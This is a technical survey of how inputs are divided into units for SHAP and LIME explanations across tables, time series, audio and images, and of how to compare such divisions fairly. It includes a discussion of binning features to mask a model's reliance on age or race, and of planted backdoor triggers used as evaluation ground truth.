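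The program had to keep the explanations consistent with the original decisions. An explanation passed if its scores added up to the outcome the model originally predicted. For income, 88.6% passed with two age ranges and 94.6% with seven. SHAP scores always add up to the model's output for the data it receives, so the failures are probably people whose predicted outcome changed when the company replaced their age. An auditor with the original data could find these people by running the model on both the original and altered data.

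Merging categories worked even better. In a second task, where the model predicted who has public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and 98% of the explanations still matched the original outcome.

The paper is inconsistent about whether these attacks change the model. In its description of the experiments, the company trains on exact ages and changes only the data given to SHAP, but in the formal definition, the model is always trained on the binned feature. The first setup would manipulate only the explanation. The second would produce a different model, which might actually depend less on age.

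### What SHAP explains when the model stays fixed

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, clarifies the case where the model does stay the same. Let $q$ be the function that replaces an age with the representative value of its bin, $x$ the person being explained and $B$ the background rows. Then

$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \text{KernelSHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

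The left side is the explanation of a model that rounds every age before using it. The right side is the explanation of the original model when the ages of the person and the background rows have already been rounded. The two are equal because KernelSHAP builds each perturbed row by combining values from $x$ with values from a background row, and rounding the ages before combining gives the same row as rounding them after.

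In the opening example, if quartile bins replace each value with the midpoint of its range, 72 becomes 62.5. The model outputs 0 for that value, and SHAP's score changes from 0.7 to −0.25. The new score is correct for 62.5, but the row being explained has 72. With thirds, 72 becomes 83.3 and the score is 0.67, close to the original.

Patel measured the effect on a random forest trained on older US census data, again to predict incomes above $50,000. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people with exact ages and with six kinds of age bins, replacing each age with the middle of its bin. Patel then reran each explainer on the exact ages to see how much the scores changed by chance. The table shows the typical change in the score for age divided by this chance variation, so a value above 1 means that binning changed the score more than a rerun did.

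| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3 quantile bins | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5 quantile bins | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10 quantile bins | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

Coarse bins had the largest effect, which isn't surprising given how much they change people's ages. The oldest of the three quantile bins runs from 44 to 90, so the model received an age of 67 for everyone in it. The actual change was about 0.02 in predicted probability, or 5% of the total of all the scores. The ratio of 59 is so large because KernelSHAP's chance variation was tiny.

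The order of the features hardly changed. The typical Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after binning was at least 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same. Binning can still badly affect one person's ranking, as in the fall from first to fifth place that Hwang and colleagues found. They chose that person to illustrate the problem, whereas Patel reports what is typical of 120 people.

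Checking the model's predictions wouldn't reveal the change either. Depending on the bins, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class even though their SHAP score for age changed more than it did in 95% of the reruns.

LIME's scores vary more by chance, which makes any ratio smaller, so its lower ratios don't show that binning affects it less. A ratio below 1 also doesn't mean that binning had no effect, because the comparisons between exact and binned ages used the same random draws. Patel had also switched off LIME's own binning to avoid binning age twice, so LIME fitted a straight line through the original ages, which smooths over the steps that the bins create.

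The main results therefore don't test the quartile boundaries that most LIME users get. Patel ran LIME with its default bins as a side experiment, and the surrogate fit the forest's outputs better, with its typical R-squared rising from about 0.54 to 0.62. But the surrogate with a boundary at 73 had an R-squared of 0.86 and still gave the value 72 a coefficient with the wrong sign. A more direct check would be to move the edges of the bin containing a person's value slightly, rerun LIME and see whether the coefficient's sign changes.

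## How are time series and audio divided into units?

A time series is a run of readings with no ready-made parts like the columns of a table. A recording of a single heartbeat may have about a hundred readings, and a record of a star's brightness several thousand. One reading means little without its neighbours, so explanations usually treat a stretch of consecutive readings as one unit. If the recording has several channels, such as the three axes of a motion sensor, whoever builds the explanation must also decide whether a unit covers one channel or all of them.

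The simplest division uses windows of equal length, the counterpart of a grid on an image. Windows need no analysis of the signal, but a border can fall in the middle of a heartbeat's main spike. Change-point methods instead put borders where the signal's behaviour changes. Skandali (2026), in *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*, uses one that chooses the borders with the lowest value of

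$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment}_i) + \beta m$$

Here $m$ is the number of borders, $C$ measures how uneven a segment is, and $\beta$ is a penalty for each border. If $C$ is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean, then $C$ is 24 when the series 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 is treated as one segment. A border in the middle lowers this to 0 but adds $\beta$, so the method adds the border only if $\beta$ is below 24. The user no longer chooses the number of segments directly, but the penalty still determines it.

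Units can also be frequency bands. A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and software can remove the waves in one band and convert the rest back into a signal. This suits evidence that runs through the whole recording. If a heartbeat classifier relies on the 50 Hz hum of one hospital's power supply, hiding one window leaves the hum in the others, but removing the band around 50 Hz removes it everywhere. Time windows are better suited to a single sharp spike, because one window can contain the whole spike, while its waves spread over many bands.

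### What replaces a missing stretch?

A hidden stretch of a time series needs replacement values, just as a hidden image region does. Suppose a greenhouse thermometer reads 20, 20, 24, 28, 24, 20, 20, and the software hides the middle three readings. One model raises a heat alarm if any reading exceeds 25, and another raises a fault alarm if two consecutive readings differ by more than 10.

| Replacement | Middle three readings | Heat alarm | Fault alarm |
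|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 24, 28, 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the stretch | 25.3, 25.3, 25.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the whole series | 22.3, 22.3, 22.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line between the neighbours | 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Stretch from a colder day | 8, 9, 8 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing a stretch with its own mean leaves a warm spell warm, so the heat alarm would still go off and the spell would score zero, much as a patch of snow does when LIME replaces it with its mean colour. Replacing the stretch with zeros creates a fault that the original didn't have, although the change is milder if the software has standardised each series beforehand, because zero is then the series' own mean. A stretch from another series has realistic values but can create jumps at its edges. The straight line works well for both alarms here, but a model that detects unusually calm periods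 would respond to the line itself.

Random noise is another option. It avoids a flat stretch, but it makes a smooth signal rough in a way that may not appear in the training data, and the result changes with every draw.

### From LEFTIST to LIMESegment

LEFTIST (Local Explainer For TIme Series classificaTion), which Guillemé and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies LIME's method to segments of a time series. *Explaining the Predictions of Time Series Classifiers* (2020) credits the group with some of the first rules for turning a presence vector back into a time series. LEFTIST fills a hidden segment with a straight line, a constant, or a random stretch from another series. According to Skandali, the random stretch worked best in the original experiments. The version in the *LEFTIST* documentation from FZI, a German research centre for information technology, instead defaults to an option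 called "straight", with ten equal segments and 1,000 perturbed copies.

Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*, object that fixed windows can split a meaningful pattern or be the wrong length for it. They extended LIME to forecasting models and compared equal windows with five other divisions:

- Exponential windows grow longer towards the end of the series.
- Slope segmentation compares every short window with its most similar counterpart elsewhere in the series. It places borders where the distance to that counterpart changes fastest.
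- Two bin methods use the same distances but group neighbouring windows whose distances fall in the same range.
- SAX segmentation replaces each reading with a letter for its level, such as a for low and c for high, and makes each run of one letter a segment. The sequence aaabbaccc therefore has four segments.

They tested the divisions with three neural networks on two air-quality datasets with inputs of 24 readings and one traffic dataset with inputs of 72. The score is the change in forecast error after hiding the highlighted readings, divided by the change after altering random ones, so a value above 1 means the highlighted readings affected the error more than random ones did. Equal windows worked well on the short inputs. On traffic, slope segmentation scored 3.39 for a convolutional network and 9.29 for a recurrent one, but only 0.18 for a plain network that forecast badly.

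Exponential windows scored below 1 for all three traffic models. Their last window covers more than half of a 72-reading input, so the explanation can't distinguish between the most recent readings, which often matter most in a forecast.

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that equal windows suit short inputs and slope-based segments suit long ones. But only the traffic data had long inputs, so the difference may come from the subject of the data rather than input length. The score also uses absolute changes, so hiding readings raises it even if the forecast improves.

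*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) addresses what the units of a time series should be, what should replace them, and which perturbed copies count as close to the original. Lecture notes from the University of Würzburg describe the procedure.

LIMESegment's division starts from short windows of a fixed length. It computes the correlation between every two windows $A$ and $B$:

$$\psi(A,B) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(A)\operatorname{Var}(B)}}$$

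The method links each window to the one it correlates with most, and joins the two if that window comes next in the series. Correlation ignores height and scale, so a small bump and a large bump of the same shape count as identical. A refinement therefore compares the ratio of mean to standard deviation, $\mu/\sigma$, on both sides of a window and joins the window to the side with the closer ratio. For example, a stretch with mean 5 has a ratio of 5 if its standard deviation is 1, and 50 if its standard deviation is 0.1. The refinement can't detect a change in noise around zero, because a stretch with mean 0 has a ratio of 0 however noisy it is. The process stops when it reaches the number of segments the user chose.

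To replace a hidden segment, LIMESegment measures how strong each frequency is in each part of the series. It looks for a frequency band that is strong and steady throughout, and converts that band alone back into a signal. It then replaces the segment with the matching stretch of this signal. The method assumes that persistent rhythms, unlike brief events, are part of the background.

That assumption fails when the classifier relies on the persistent rhythm. If it detects a disease from a steady tremor in a hand's movement, the replacement puts the tremor back into every hidden segment, so the segments score close to zero. The same problem occurs in images when an inpainting network replaces snow with more snow.

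LIME's image weights depend only on how many units are off, but LIMESegment weights each perturbed copy by how far its signal is from the original. It measures this distance with dynamic time warping, which can stretch or compress time to match two series before comparing them. The series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 differ at two of four positions, but their warping distance is 0 because they have the same bump at different times. A copy that has lost a large spike gets a low weight, while one that has lost a flat stretch keeps a high weight. LIMESegment then fits a ridge regression to the presence vectors, as LIME does.

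Sivill and Flach report that LIMESegment outperforms earlier adaptations of LIME on a variety of classification tasks. An undergraduate project, *Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks for Pre-Symptomatic Pathogen Exposure Detection* (Richards, 2023), shows that how well the replacement works depends on the kind of signal. Richards extended LIMESegment to several channels and applied it to smartwatch data from people who later tested positive for COVID. The background signal looked plausible for a jagged stress measure, but it added steps during sleep to the step counts and rapid spikes to a smooth energy score. It did worst on a channel that records only "asleep" or "awake", because a sum of waves doesn't stay at two values.

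In the results that Richards tabulates, every explanation changed after noise with a standard deviation of one millionth was added to data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. This is weak evidence of sensitivity to noise, because with noise this small the explanations would probably also have changed between two runs on the unaltered input. Random sampling is a more likely cause, and the fault may lie in the extension to several channels.

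### Does the number of segments matter more than the borders?

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a time series into segments, including equal windows and LIMESegment's method. It computed SHAP explanations for four classifiers on five datasets, which included recordings of gestures, eye movements, weightlifting and the brightness of stars. To hide a segment, it replaced the segment's values with either zeros or values from the average training series.

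For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the explanation scores hardly varied with the segmentation or the replacement. Papadeas and colleagues therefore recommend equal windows, which require no computation and usually did at least as well as the alternatives. They explain the similar scores by noting that the other methods often produced segments of nearly equal length too. This limits the result, because the experiment may have compared eight fairly similar divisions.

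The star data were the main exception, because three of the methods cut these series into a few very long segments and some very short ones. With a neural network as the classifier, these three methods did worse than the others when zeros replaced hidden segments and the test corrupted readings with random noise. They did better when the test replaced readings with an overall mean, especially when the average series replaced hidden segments. Neither uneven nor even segments were clearly better, because the ranking depended on how the test corrupted the signal.

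The paper's abstract and conclusion also state that the number of segments matters more than the segmentation method. That may well be true, but the paper reports no experiment that varies the number while keeping the method fixed. Its results support only the weaker claim that the method seldom mattered much.

Skandali's experiments come closer to testing the size of the units. They use TSHAP, a method by Nguyen and Ifrim that slides a window along the series and scores each position against everything outside it. To test an explanation, Skandali set the 10% of readings with the strongest scores to zero, separately for positive and negative scores, and compared the two outputs. The classifier and its training stayed the same, and only the window length changed. Higher values are better:

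| Dataset | Window of about 1% of the series | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPointMaleVersusFemale | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| ECG200 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Coffee | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Strawberry | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The best window length is different for each of the four datasets, so no single default could suit them all, and a user would need to run such a test to know the right length. The test disturbs the same share of readings in every column, so longer windows don't gain an advantage simply by removing more of the signal.

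Skandali also varied the number of change points in LIMESegment, but that result is harder to interpret. The test reverses the order of readings inside the top segment and measures how much the predicted class's probability changes. On Chinatown, a set of series with 24 readings each, the score was 0.37 with seven change points and 0.004 with fifteen. Fifteen change points leave an average of 1.5 readings per segment, and reversing a segment of one reading changes nothing. Two plotted examples, from GunPointMaleVersusFemale and Strawberry, are better evidence that the explanation itself changed, because different numbers of change points produced top segments with no reading in common.

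To avoid choosing a number, Skandali combines the penalty method from the start of this section with TSHAP's scoring rule. For a segment $A$ and the rest of the series $B$, the score is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(A,B) - f(B)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(A) - f(\varnothing)\big]$$

where $f(B)$, for example, is the output when the software keeps only $B$ and fills $A$ from the average training series. This is the Shapley value of a game with two players. It doesn't dilute joint evidence the way the earlier methods do. If a model outputs 1 only when all ten segments are present, each segment scores 0.5. It also scores 0.5 if any one of the ten is enough. The drawback is that ten scores of 0.5 add up to 5 when the output changed by only 1, because each segment's score comes from a different game. Readers can compare the scores but can't treat them as shares of the prediction.

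### Dividing a segment's score by its length

A segment has one score, but most tests rank single readings. Giving every reading the full score of its segment counts long segments many times over. Papadeas and colleagues divide the score by the segment's length instead:

$$\phi_{\text{reading}} = \frac{\phi_S}{|S|}$$

Suppose a segment of 100 readings scores 0.5 and a segment of 5 readings scores 0.2. If the scores aren't divided by segment length, the test removes the long segment first. With the division, each reading in the long segment gets 0.005 and each reading in the short one gets 0.04, so the test removes the short segment first. The scores of the readings in each segment then add up to the segment's score.

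The division improved the test scores in the large majority of cases. It helped most when segments were very uneven and made almost no difference with equal windows, where every score is divided by nearly the same number. Part of the gain comes from the test itself, which removes a set share of readings at a time, so ranking segments by effect per reading does better on it. The undivided scores are still better for finding which event in a recording mattered most, since the long segment above contributed more than twice as much as the short one.

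The choice between zeros and the average series mattered in only a few cases. On the gesture data with MiniRocket, a fast classifier that slides thousands of small filters along the series, the average did better when the test replaced readings with values from another class. Zeros did better when the test injected noise or means. Papadeas and colleagues favour the average because it resembles real data, which is a sensible reason, but their tests don't show which is better overall.

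Newer methods try to fit units more closely to the signal's structure. *ShapeX* (2025) learns short characteristic shapes from training data, finds where each occurs in a new series, and computes Shapley values for those stretches. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) uses groups of related channels within a time segment as units. Its explanations stayed similar when the background series changed, while KernelSHAP's changed the most. However, the comparison used only one test series from each of four datasets.

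### Cutting a recording by time and frequency

Audio is a time series with tens of thousands of readings per second. People can check its units by ear, which they can't do with a temperature curve, so a good unit should be something a listener can recognise.

Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017) adapted LIME to sound in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, calling their version SLIME. It can divide audio into slices of time, frequency components, or rectangular blocks of a spectrogram, which cover a range of frequencies during a stretch of time. Mishra et al. recommend time slices of at least 100 milliseconds because shorter ones are hard to hear clearly.

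They explained two classifiers that decide whether one second of music contains singing. A decision tree was right 71.4% of the time and a random forest 76.3%, while always answering "singing" would have been right 57.5% of the time. SLIME cut each excerpt into ten slices, numbered 0 to 9, and listed the three with the most influence. Two excerpts contained singing for only 400 milliseconds:

| Slices with singing | Decision tree's top three | Random forest's top three |
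|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 6, 5, 3 | 0, 2, 6 |
| 6 to 9 | 0, 4, 6 | 6, 9, 8 |

Three randomly chosen slices would include an average of 1.2 with singing. The tree's explanations include one such slice for each excerpt, and the forest's include two for one excerpt and three for the other. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the tree doesn't generalise and may be responding to the start of loud instrumental notes. The explanations suggest this, but both excerpts come from the same song. The classifiers also process sound in overlapping 200-millisecond frames, so hiding one slice changes frames that cover its neighbours.

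When voice and instruments sound together, time slices have a more basic limit, because they can show when the important sound occurred but not which sound it was. Spectrogram blocks help a little. To explain a neural network that detects singing, SLIME divided 1.6 seconds of music into 24 blocks, using six stretches of time and four frequency ranges. In one excerpt, Mishra and colleagues converted the top three blocks back to sound, and all three contained singing.

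They also compared the blocks with saliency maps, which use the network's gradients to mark influential points on the spectrogram. Across 1,349 excerpts, the top three blocks covered only an eighth of the spectrogram but contained an average of 46.5% of the marked points. This average is clearly better than chance, although the figure was below 10% in some excerpts. However, a saliency map is another explanation, not a record of what the network used.

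More samples made the blocks more stable from run to run, but the running time rose in proportion, to about five minutes per explanation for 10,000 samples on an ordinary computer of the time. Mishra and colleagues settled on 1,000 samples.

### Separating the instruments

A voice and a guitar often share frequencies at the same moment, so a rectangle on a spectrogram can't isolate either. *audioLIME* (2020) instead uses source separation, in which a trained network splits a recording into tracks such as vocals and drums. Each track is a unit, which the software switches off by leaving it out of the mix. Like the learned object masks for images, the tracks match categories that people already have names for.

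Suppose a four-second clip has a guitar throughout, and a singer and a drummer who both perform only in the third second. A classifier gives "singing" a score of 0.9, but it has learned to recognise songs by their drums and would give 0.1 without them. If the units are one-second slices, the third slice gets an importance of 0.8 and the others get 0. This explanation looks reassuring because the singer performs in that second. If the units are separated tracks, the drums get 0.8 and the voice gets 0, which shows that the classifier is relying on the drums.

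The tracks can miss timing that the slices capture. If the drummer played throughout and the classifier responded only to a drum roll in the third second, the track explanation would show that the drums mattered but not when. Cutting each of the three tracks into four slices would give 12 units and identify both the instrument and the moment, but it would require more model calls and spread the evidence over more units.

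*Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) tested the method on a deliberately confused music classifier and found that the method could explain the classifier's odd behaviour. The experiments used clips of two or three seconds and did not divide them in time. The paper acknowledges that the explanations identify an important component but not which of its qualities matter, so a high score for the vocals could reflect the melody, the language or the singer's timbre.

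The separator can also make mistakes, and these enter the explanation directly. Return to the clip where only the drums matter, and suppose the separator puts a quarter of the drum sound into the vocal track. The result depends on how the classifier responds to quieter drums. Under equal weights, the scores are:

| Track | Perfect separation | Leak, output proportional to drum loudness | Leak, any faint drum sound is enough |
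|---|---|---|---|
| Drums | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Voice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Guitar | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the classifier can recognise the drums from the leaked quarter alone. Either voice or drums is enough evidence, so the two split the score equally, even though the classifier ignores singing.

A separator may also lose some of the sound, so its tracks no longer add up to the original recording. Even the copy with every unit present then differs from the recording, and the explanation describes a prediction for slightly different audio. Comparing the classifier's outputs for the two versions takes one extra call. The missing sound could be treated as its own unit, which would show whether the classifier uses it.

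Because the units are sounds, a person can check for leaks by playing the vocal track alone. This is easier than checking a superpixel, but a classifier may respond to a leak too faint for the listener to notice. *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (2022) reports that explanations often failed to highlight the parts of audio and image inputs that had been altered to change a classifier's prediction.

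*LMAC-TD* (2024) produces a listenable explanation by training a decoder, with an architecture borrowed from source separation, to turn the classifier's internal representations into sound. The explanation doesn't have to match a named instrument, so it could in principle contain only part of a voice. But the method requires access to the classifier's internals, and errors in the decoder can affect the explanation.

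### Words and phonemes in speech

Speech has natural units that most music lacks. An alignment program can match a transcript to the recording and estimate when each word starts and ends. The explanation method can then silence one word at a time and measure the change in a classifier's score, such as its score for "angry". The result is a list of words, as in a text explanation, but each unit also includes how the speaker said the word. If silencing "fine" in "I'm fine" lowers the score, the cause could be the word or a sarcastic tone.

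The borders are only estimates, and neighbouring speech sounds blend into each other. Cutting exactly at the end of a word can leave a trace of it in the next one, or create a click that the model responds to. Silence is also informative, because a pause can suggest hesitation.

Tone of voice can't be removed from a recording the way a word can be silenced. Software can instead raise the pitch of the whole recording, change its speed or add background noise, and record how the output changes. This can separate the effect of tone from that of wording, but the scores depend on the size of the change. Raising the pitch by two semitones has no natural equivalent in silenced words, so ranking "pitch" above the word "fine" in a single list would mean little.

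For a speech recogniser, the units can be as small as phonemes, the individual sounds that distinguish words. If a recording comes with hand-marked phoneme times, a researcher can check whether the explanation of a recognised "t" highlights the moment when the speaker said it. Most explanations of images and texts cannot be checked against a known location in this way. However, the marked time is only where the evidence is expected to be. People identify a "t" partly from how it changes the vowel next to it, and if a recogniser does the same, the explanation should also give the vowel a high score.

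## How can two ways of dividing the same input be compared fairly?

Most comparisons of units have no known answer to check against, so researchers rely on scores such as stability, R-squared and deletion. One division can score better than another for reasons unrelated to whether its explanation is right.

### Scores that depend on the number of units

Suppose the parts of an image together raise a model's output by 0.8, and the linear surrogate is typically off by 0.1. With 500 perturbed copies, the sampling error of each coefficient is about 0.01 whether the image is divided into 8 units or 80. But the average coefficient is 0.1 with 8 units and 0.01 with 80, so a second run would reorder many of the 80 units by chance. With the same number of queries, a coarse division therefore looks more stable even if its borders are arbitrary, as in the 4 by 4 grid that Telnoff and colleagues laid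 over scanned documents.

One remedy is to compare divisions with the same number of units. Knab and colleagues did this when they compared Segment Anything with four older algorithms. They ran each explanation 16 times, and the average standard deviation of the coefficients was 0.010 for their own method and 0.011 or 0.012 for the others. They attribute the difference to the segmentation, but it is tiny. When the number of units is the same, the placement of the borders seems to have little effect on how much the coefficients vary between runs.

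Giving both divisions the same number of units can't help if the question is how many units to use. It then makes sense to compare them twice, first with the same number of queries and then with enough queries for each division's scores to settle. The first comparison shows which division gives the better explanation for a limited number of queries, and the second shows which gives the better explanation when the number of queries doesn't matter.

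R-squared has a more basic problem, because each surrogate is tested on its own perturbed copies. If the whole image is a single unit, only two copies are possible, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The explanation then has an R-squared of 1 but doesn't show where the evidence is. If one division merges units of the other, both surrogates can be tested on the same copies, in which whole merged units are hidden. The coarser surrogate still has an advantage, because LIME fitted it to copies of that kind.

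Tests that add noise to the image can also mix changes in the segments with changes in the classifier's response. *LIMEcraft* notes that noise changes the automatic superpixels, so the explanation can change even if the model treats both images alike. In Knab and colleagues' experiment, adding noise reduced the number of predictions that the explanation alone preserved from 68 to 58 with quickshift, but only from 77 to 76 with Segment Anything. Some of quickshift's loss may come from new segment borders and some from the classifier. Reusing the clean image's segments on the noisy image would separate the two effects.

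### One decisive strip, two deletion scores

Regions also differ in area. Suppose an image consists of ten equal vertical strips, and a model outputs 1 if strip 3 is visible and 0 otherwise. Division A has five units, with strip 3 on its own and the other nine strips shared among four units. Division B also has five units, but strip 3 belongs to a unit of six strips, and each of the other four strips is its own unit. Both explanations correctly give the unit containing strip 3 a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0.

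The table gives their deletion scores, computed as the average output over all steps, including the intact image. Lower is better.

| How the test removes the image | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| One unit at a time | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| One strip at a time, strip 3 first within its unit | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One strip at a time, strip 3 last within its unit | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Removing one unit at a time makes divisions A and B look equally good, although A narrows the evidence to 10% of the image and B only to 60%. With a real model, this test can even favour the larger unit, as may have happened in the MorphoSHAP comparison.

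Measuring the curve by area removed is fairer, but ties become a problem. All six strips in B's large unit have the same score, so the software has to remove them in an arbitrary order. B's deletion score ranges from 0.09 to 0.55 depending on that order, with an average of 0.32. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* breaks ties in a fixed, arbitrary order. Averaging over several random orders would reduce the effect of chance. Giving every pixel its own score leaves fewer ties, which may be one reason per-pixel maps did better in that study.

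Explanations with the same number of units can cover different amounts of the image. Knab and colleagues' explanations still covered more of the image with Segment Anything than with quickshift, so a test that removes the whole explanation hides more of the image with Segment Anything.

### Some divisions hide more than others

Two divisions can differ in how well the same replacement hides their units. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured this by hiding superpixels in random order and averaging the probability the model still gave to the original class. A high average means the model could still recognise what was left. The average typically varied by 0.188 with the replacement, 0.074 with the number of superpixels, 0.055 with the model and 0.037 with the superpixels' shape.

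The effect of the number of superpixels depends on how the hidden ones are filled. The model recognised images better with large hidden superpixels when the fill was one fixed colour, but with small ones when the fill was inpainting. Sokol and Flach found that LIME's mean-colour fill also hides less as superpixels shrink. An experiment that compares 20 superpixels with 200 therefore also changes how strongly the fill hides the image content.

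The shape of the superpixels can also leak information. Blücher and colleagues compared squares, SLIC and Segment Anything on images with about 75 superpixels each. With simple fills, the masks from Segment Anything left the image easiest to recognise, probably because the patches keep the objects' outlines. Inpainting reversed the order, since object-shaped holes are harder to fill convincingly. They conclude that object masks are generally not worth using to make the altered images more reliable. This doesn't imply that object masks give worse explanations.

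The effect of a fill also depends on how the model was trained. A ResNet-50 trained with heavily altered images still gave confident predictions when flat patches covered much of the picture, but the standard version did not. A fill that worked in one paper may therefore fail on another model with the same name.

### Does Symmetric Relevance Gain solve the problem?

The content used to replace removed regions can change which explanation method ranks best. Blücher and colleagues compared three methods that use a network's internals: saliency, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. When they filled removed regions from random training images, integrated gradients ranked best if they removed the most influential regions first, and worst if they started with the least influential. When they used a diffusion model to fill the regions with realistic content, integrated gradients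 ranked worst in the first test and best in the second.

They explain this with the score of a random ranking, $R$. Let $M$ be the average output when the most influential regions go first, and $L$ the average when the least influential go first. A good explanation has a low $M$ and a high $L$, so its improvements over a random ranking are $R - M$ and $L - R$. The first can't exceed $R$ and the second can't exceed $1 - R$. If a harsh fill destroys the prediction almost immediately, $R$ might be 0.1, which leaves the first test very little room to separate good explanations from bad ones. Symmetric Relevance Gain adds the two improvements:

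$$(R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

$R$ cancels, and the highest possible score is 1 whatever the fill.

Blücher and colleagues ranked explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, using 40 combinations of replacement method, superpixel count and network. This produced 17 different rankings when the most influential regions were removed first and 23 when the least influential were removed first. Symmetric Relevance Gain produced only 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

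This is good evidence for comparing methods, but not directly for comparing divisions, because within each set-up all the methods had their scores averaged over the same superpixels. Testing each division by removing its own units would reintroduce the differences in area. Both divisions should therefore be tested with the same removal steps, such as equal numbers of pixels.

How the software breaks ties can still change the score. In the strip example, division A has a Symmetric Relevance Gain of 0.82. Division B scores 0.36 if the software breaks ties in the same order for both removals. But if the software makes the second list by reversing the first, the ties are reversed too, and B can score anywhere from −0.09 to 0.82, so a correct explanation could score worse than a random one.

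The score also doesn't remove the advantage of testing an explanation with the same fill that produced it. In Blücher and colleagues' test with a simple inpainting algorithm, Shapley values computed with that algorithm scored 0.47, while those computed with a flat mean colour scored 0.40. When the test used the mean colour, the order reversed. Replacing a grid with SLIC added only 0.02 to 0.03 in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. The networks and settings differ, but a mismatched fill could outweigh a real difference between divisions.

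A comparison is convincing only if the same division wins with several different fills. Papadeas and colleagues tried several fills on time series, and on the star data the winner changed with the fill. Their two measures also treat negative scores differently. One ranks readings by the absolute size of their scores, while the other ignores readings with zero or negative scores. A segment that strongly lowers the prediction is therefore among the first removed under one measure and ignored by the other.

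Even a well-designed score may not show which map is more useful. Pihlgren and Främling doubt that such scores can compare different kinds of map, because people probably read large highlighted regions differently from heatmaps or marked edges.

### Planting the evidence

The alternative is to build a model whose evidence is already known. If the researcher has made sure that the model relies on a marked region, an explanation's overlap with that region measures faithfulness, whereas overlap in the malaria experiment by Schallner and colleagues measured only plausibility.

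In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover draw random circles, squares and crosses on small images and compute each label from the shapes using a formula with known weights, such as 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. They generate explanations for both the formula and a small network trained to imitate it. The formula is the safer test for a black-box method, because a trained network might compute the right answers in a different way.

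Even when a rule's weights are known, they still aren't always the right scores for an explanation. One of their rules outputs 1 if the number of one shape minus half the number of another is at least 0. If those shapes are circles and squares, an image with two circles and one square still gets a 1 after either circle is removed. An explanation that hides one circle at a time would correctly give each circle a score of 0, although circles have the largest weight in the rule.

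*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids part of this problem by using artificial birds whose parts can be removed. Removing a part leaves no grey patch, and the change in the model's output gives a direct score for that part. Neither dataset includes a comparison of superpixel algorithms, though both would be suitable for making one.

Planting a backdoor in a more ordinary classifier gives it a known piece of evidence to use. An attacker trains the network to predict a chosen class whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears. *BayLIME* (2020) measures how well explanations find such triggers, but it replaces LIME's usual superpixels with squares of one pixel or 2 by 2 pixels because these suit typical triggers. This is sensible for finding a backdoor, but it means the test can't show whether small squares are better in general. *BayLIME* also measures the distance between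 the explanation and the trigger, because overlap is zero both for a near miss and for a highlight in the opposite corner.

The clearest use of planted evidence to compare units comes from time series, where *GroupSegment-SHAP* reports 24.4% higher overlap with planted patterns than its best competitor. But each pattern covers a group of channels during a stretch of time, which is the same form as the method's own units. If a pattern occupies three of six channels for 20 readings, a method whose units include all six channels could find exactly the right 20 readings and still have an overlap of only 0.5. The result shows that matching units help when the evidence has this form, but it doesn't show how often real evidence has it.

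*Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) studies models that use a business process's event log to predict how the process will continue. Its artificial log has known points where the process changes, so the study can check whether a segmentation finds them. This tests the segment borders but not the scores given to the segments, and a model might not base its prediction on those segments even if they are correct.

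*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that plants a decisive feature at a known place in a time series and scores explanations against it. One score is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the planted window. If each unit has 25 readings, the planted window has 10, and every reading in a unit gets the same value, even a perfect explanation can't score above 0.4. Reporting this ceiling next to the actual score would help readers tell whether a low score comes from units that are too coarse or from wrong attributions.

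A neutral test would plant several kinds of evidence in the images, such as a small spot, a whole object, a texture across the image and two distant parts that matter only in combination. No division is likely to do best on all of these. The closest test on real images is still Telnoff and colleagues' search for identification codes.

### Choosing and reporting units in practice

Sokol and Flach mainly advise fitting the units to the question and the person asking it. *LIMEcraft* likewise recommends consulting an expert in the field about the segmentation. The identification codes somewhat support this advice, but equal windows did about as well as more elaborate segments on most time series, so a special division needs a reason. Sokol and Flach also concede that letting users design the units is hard to automate.

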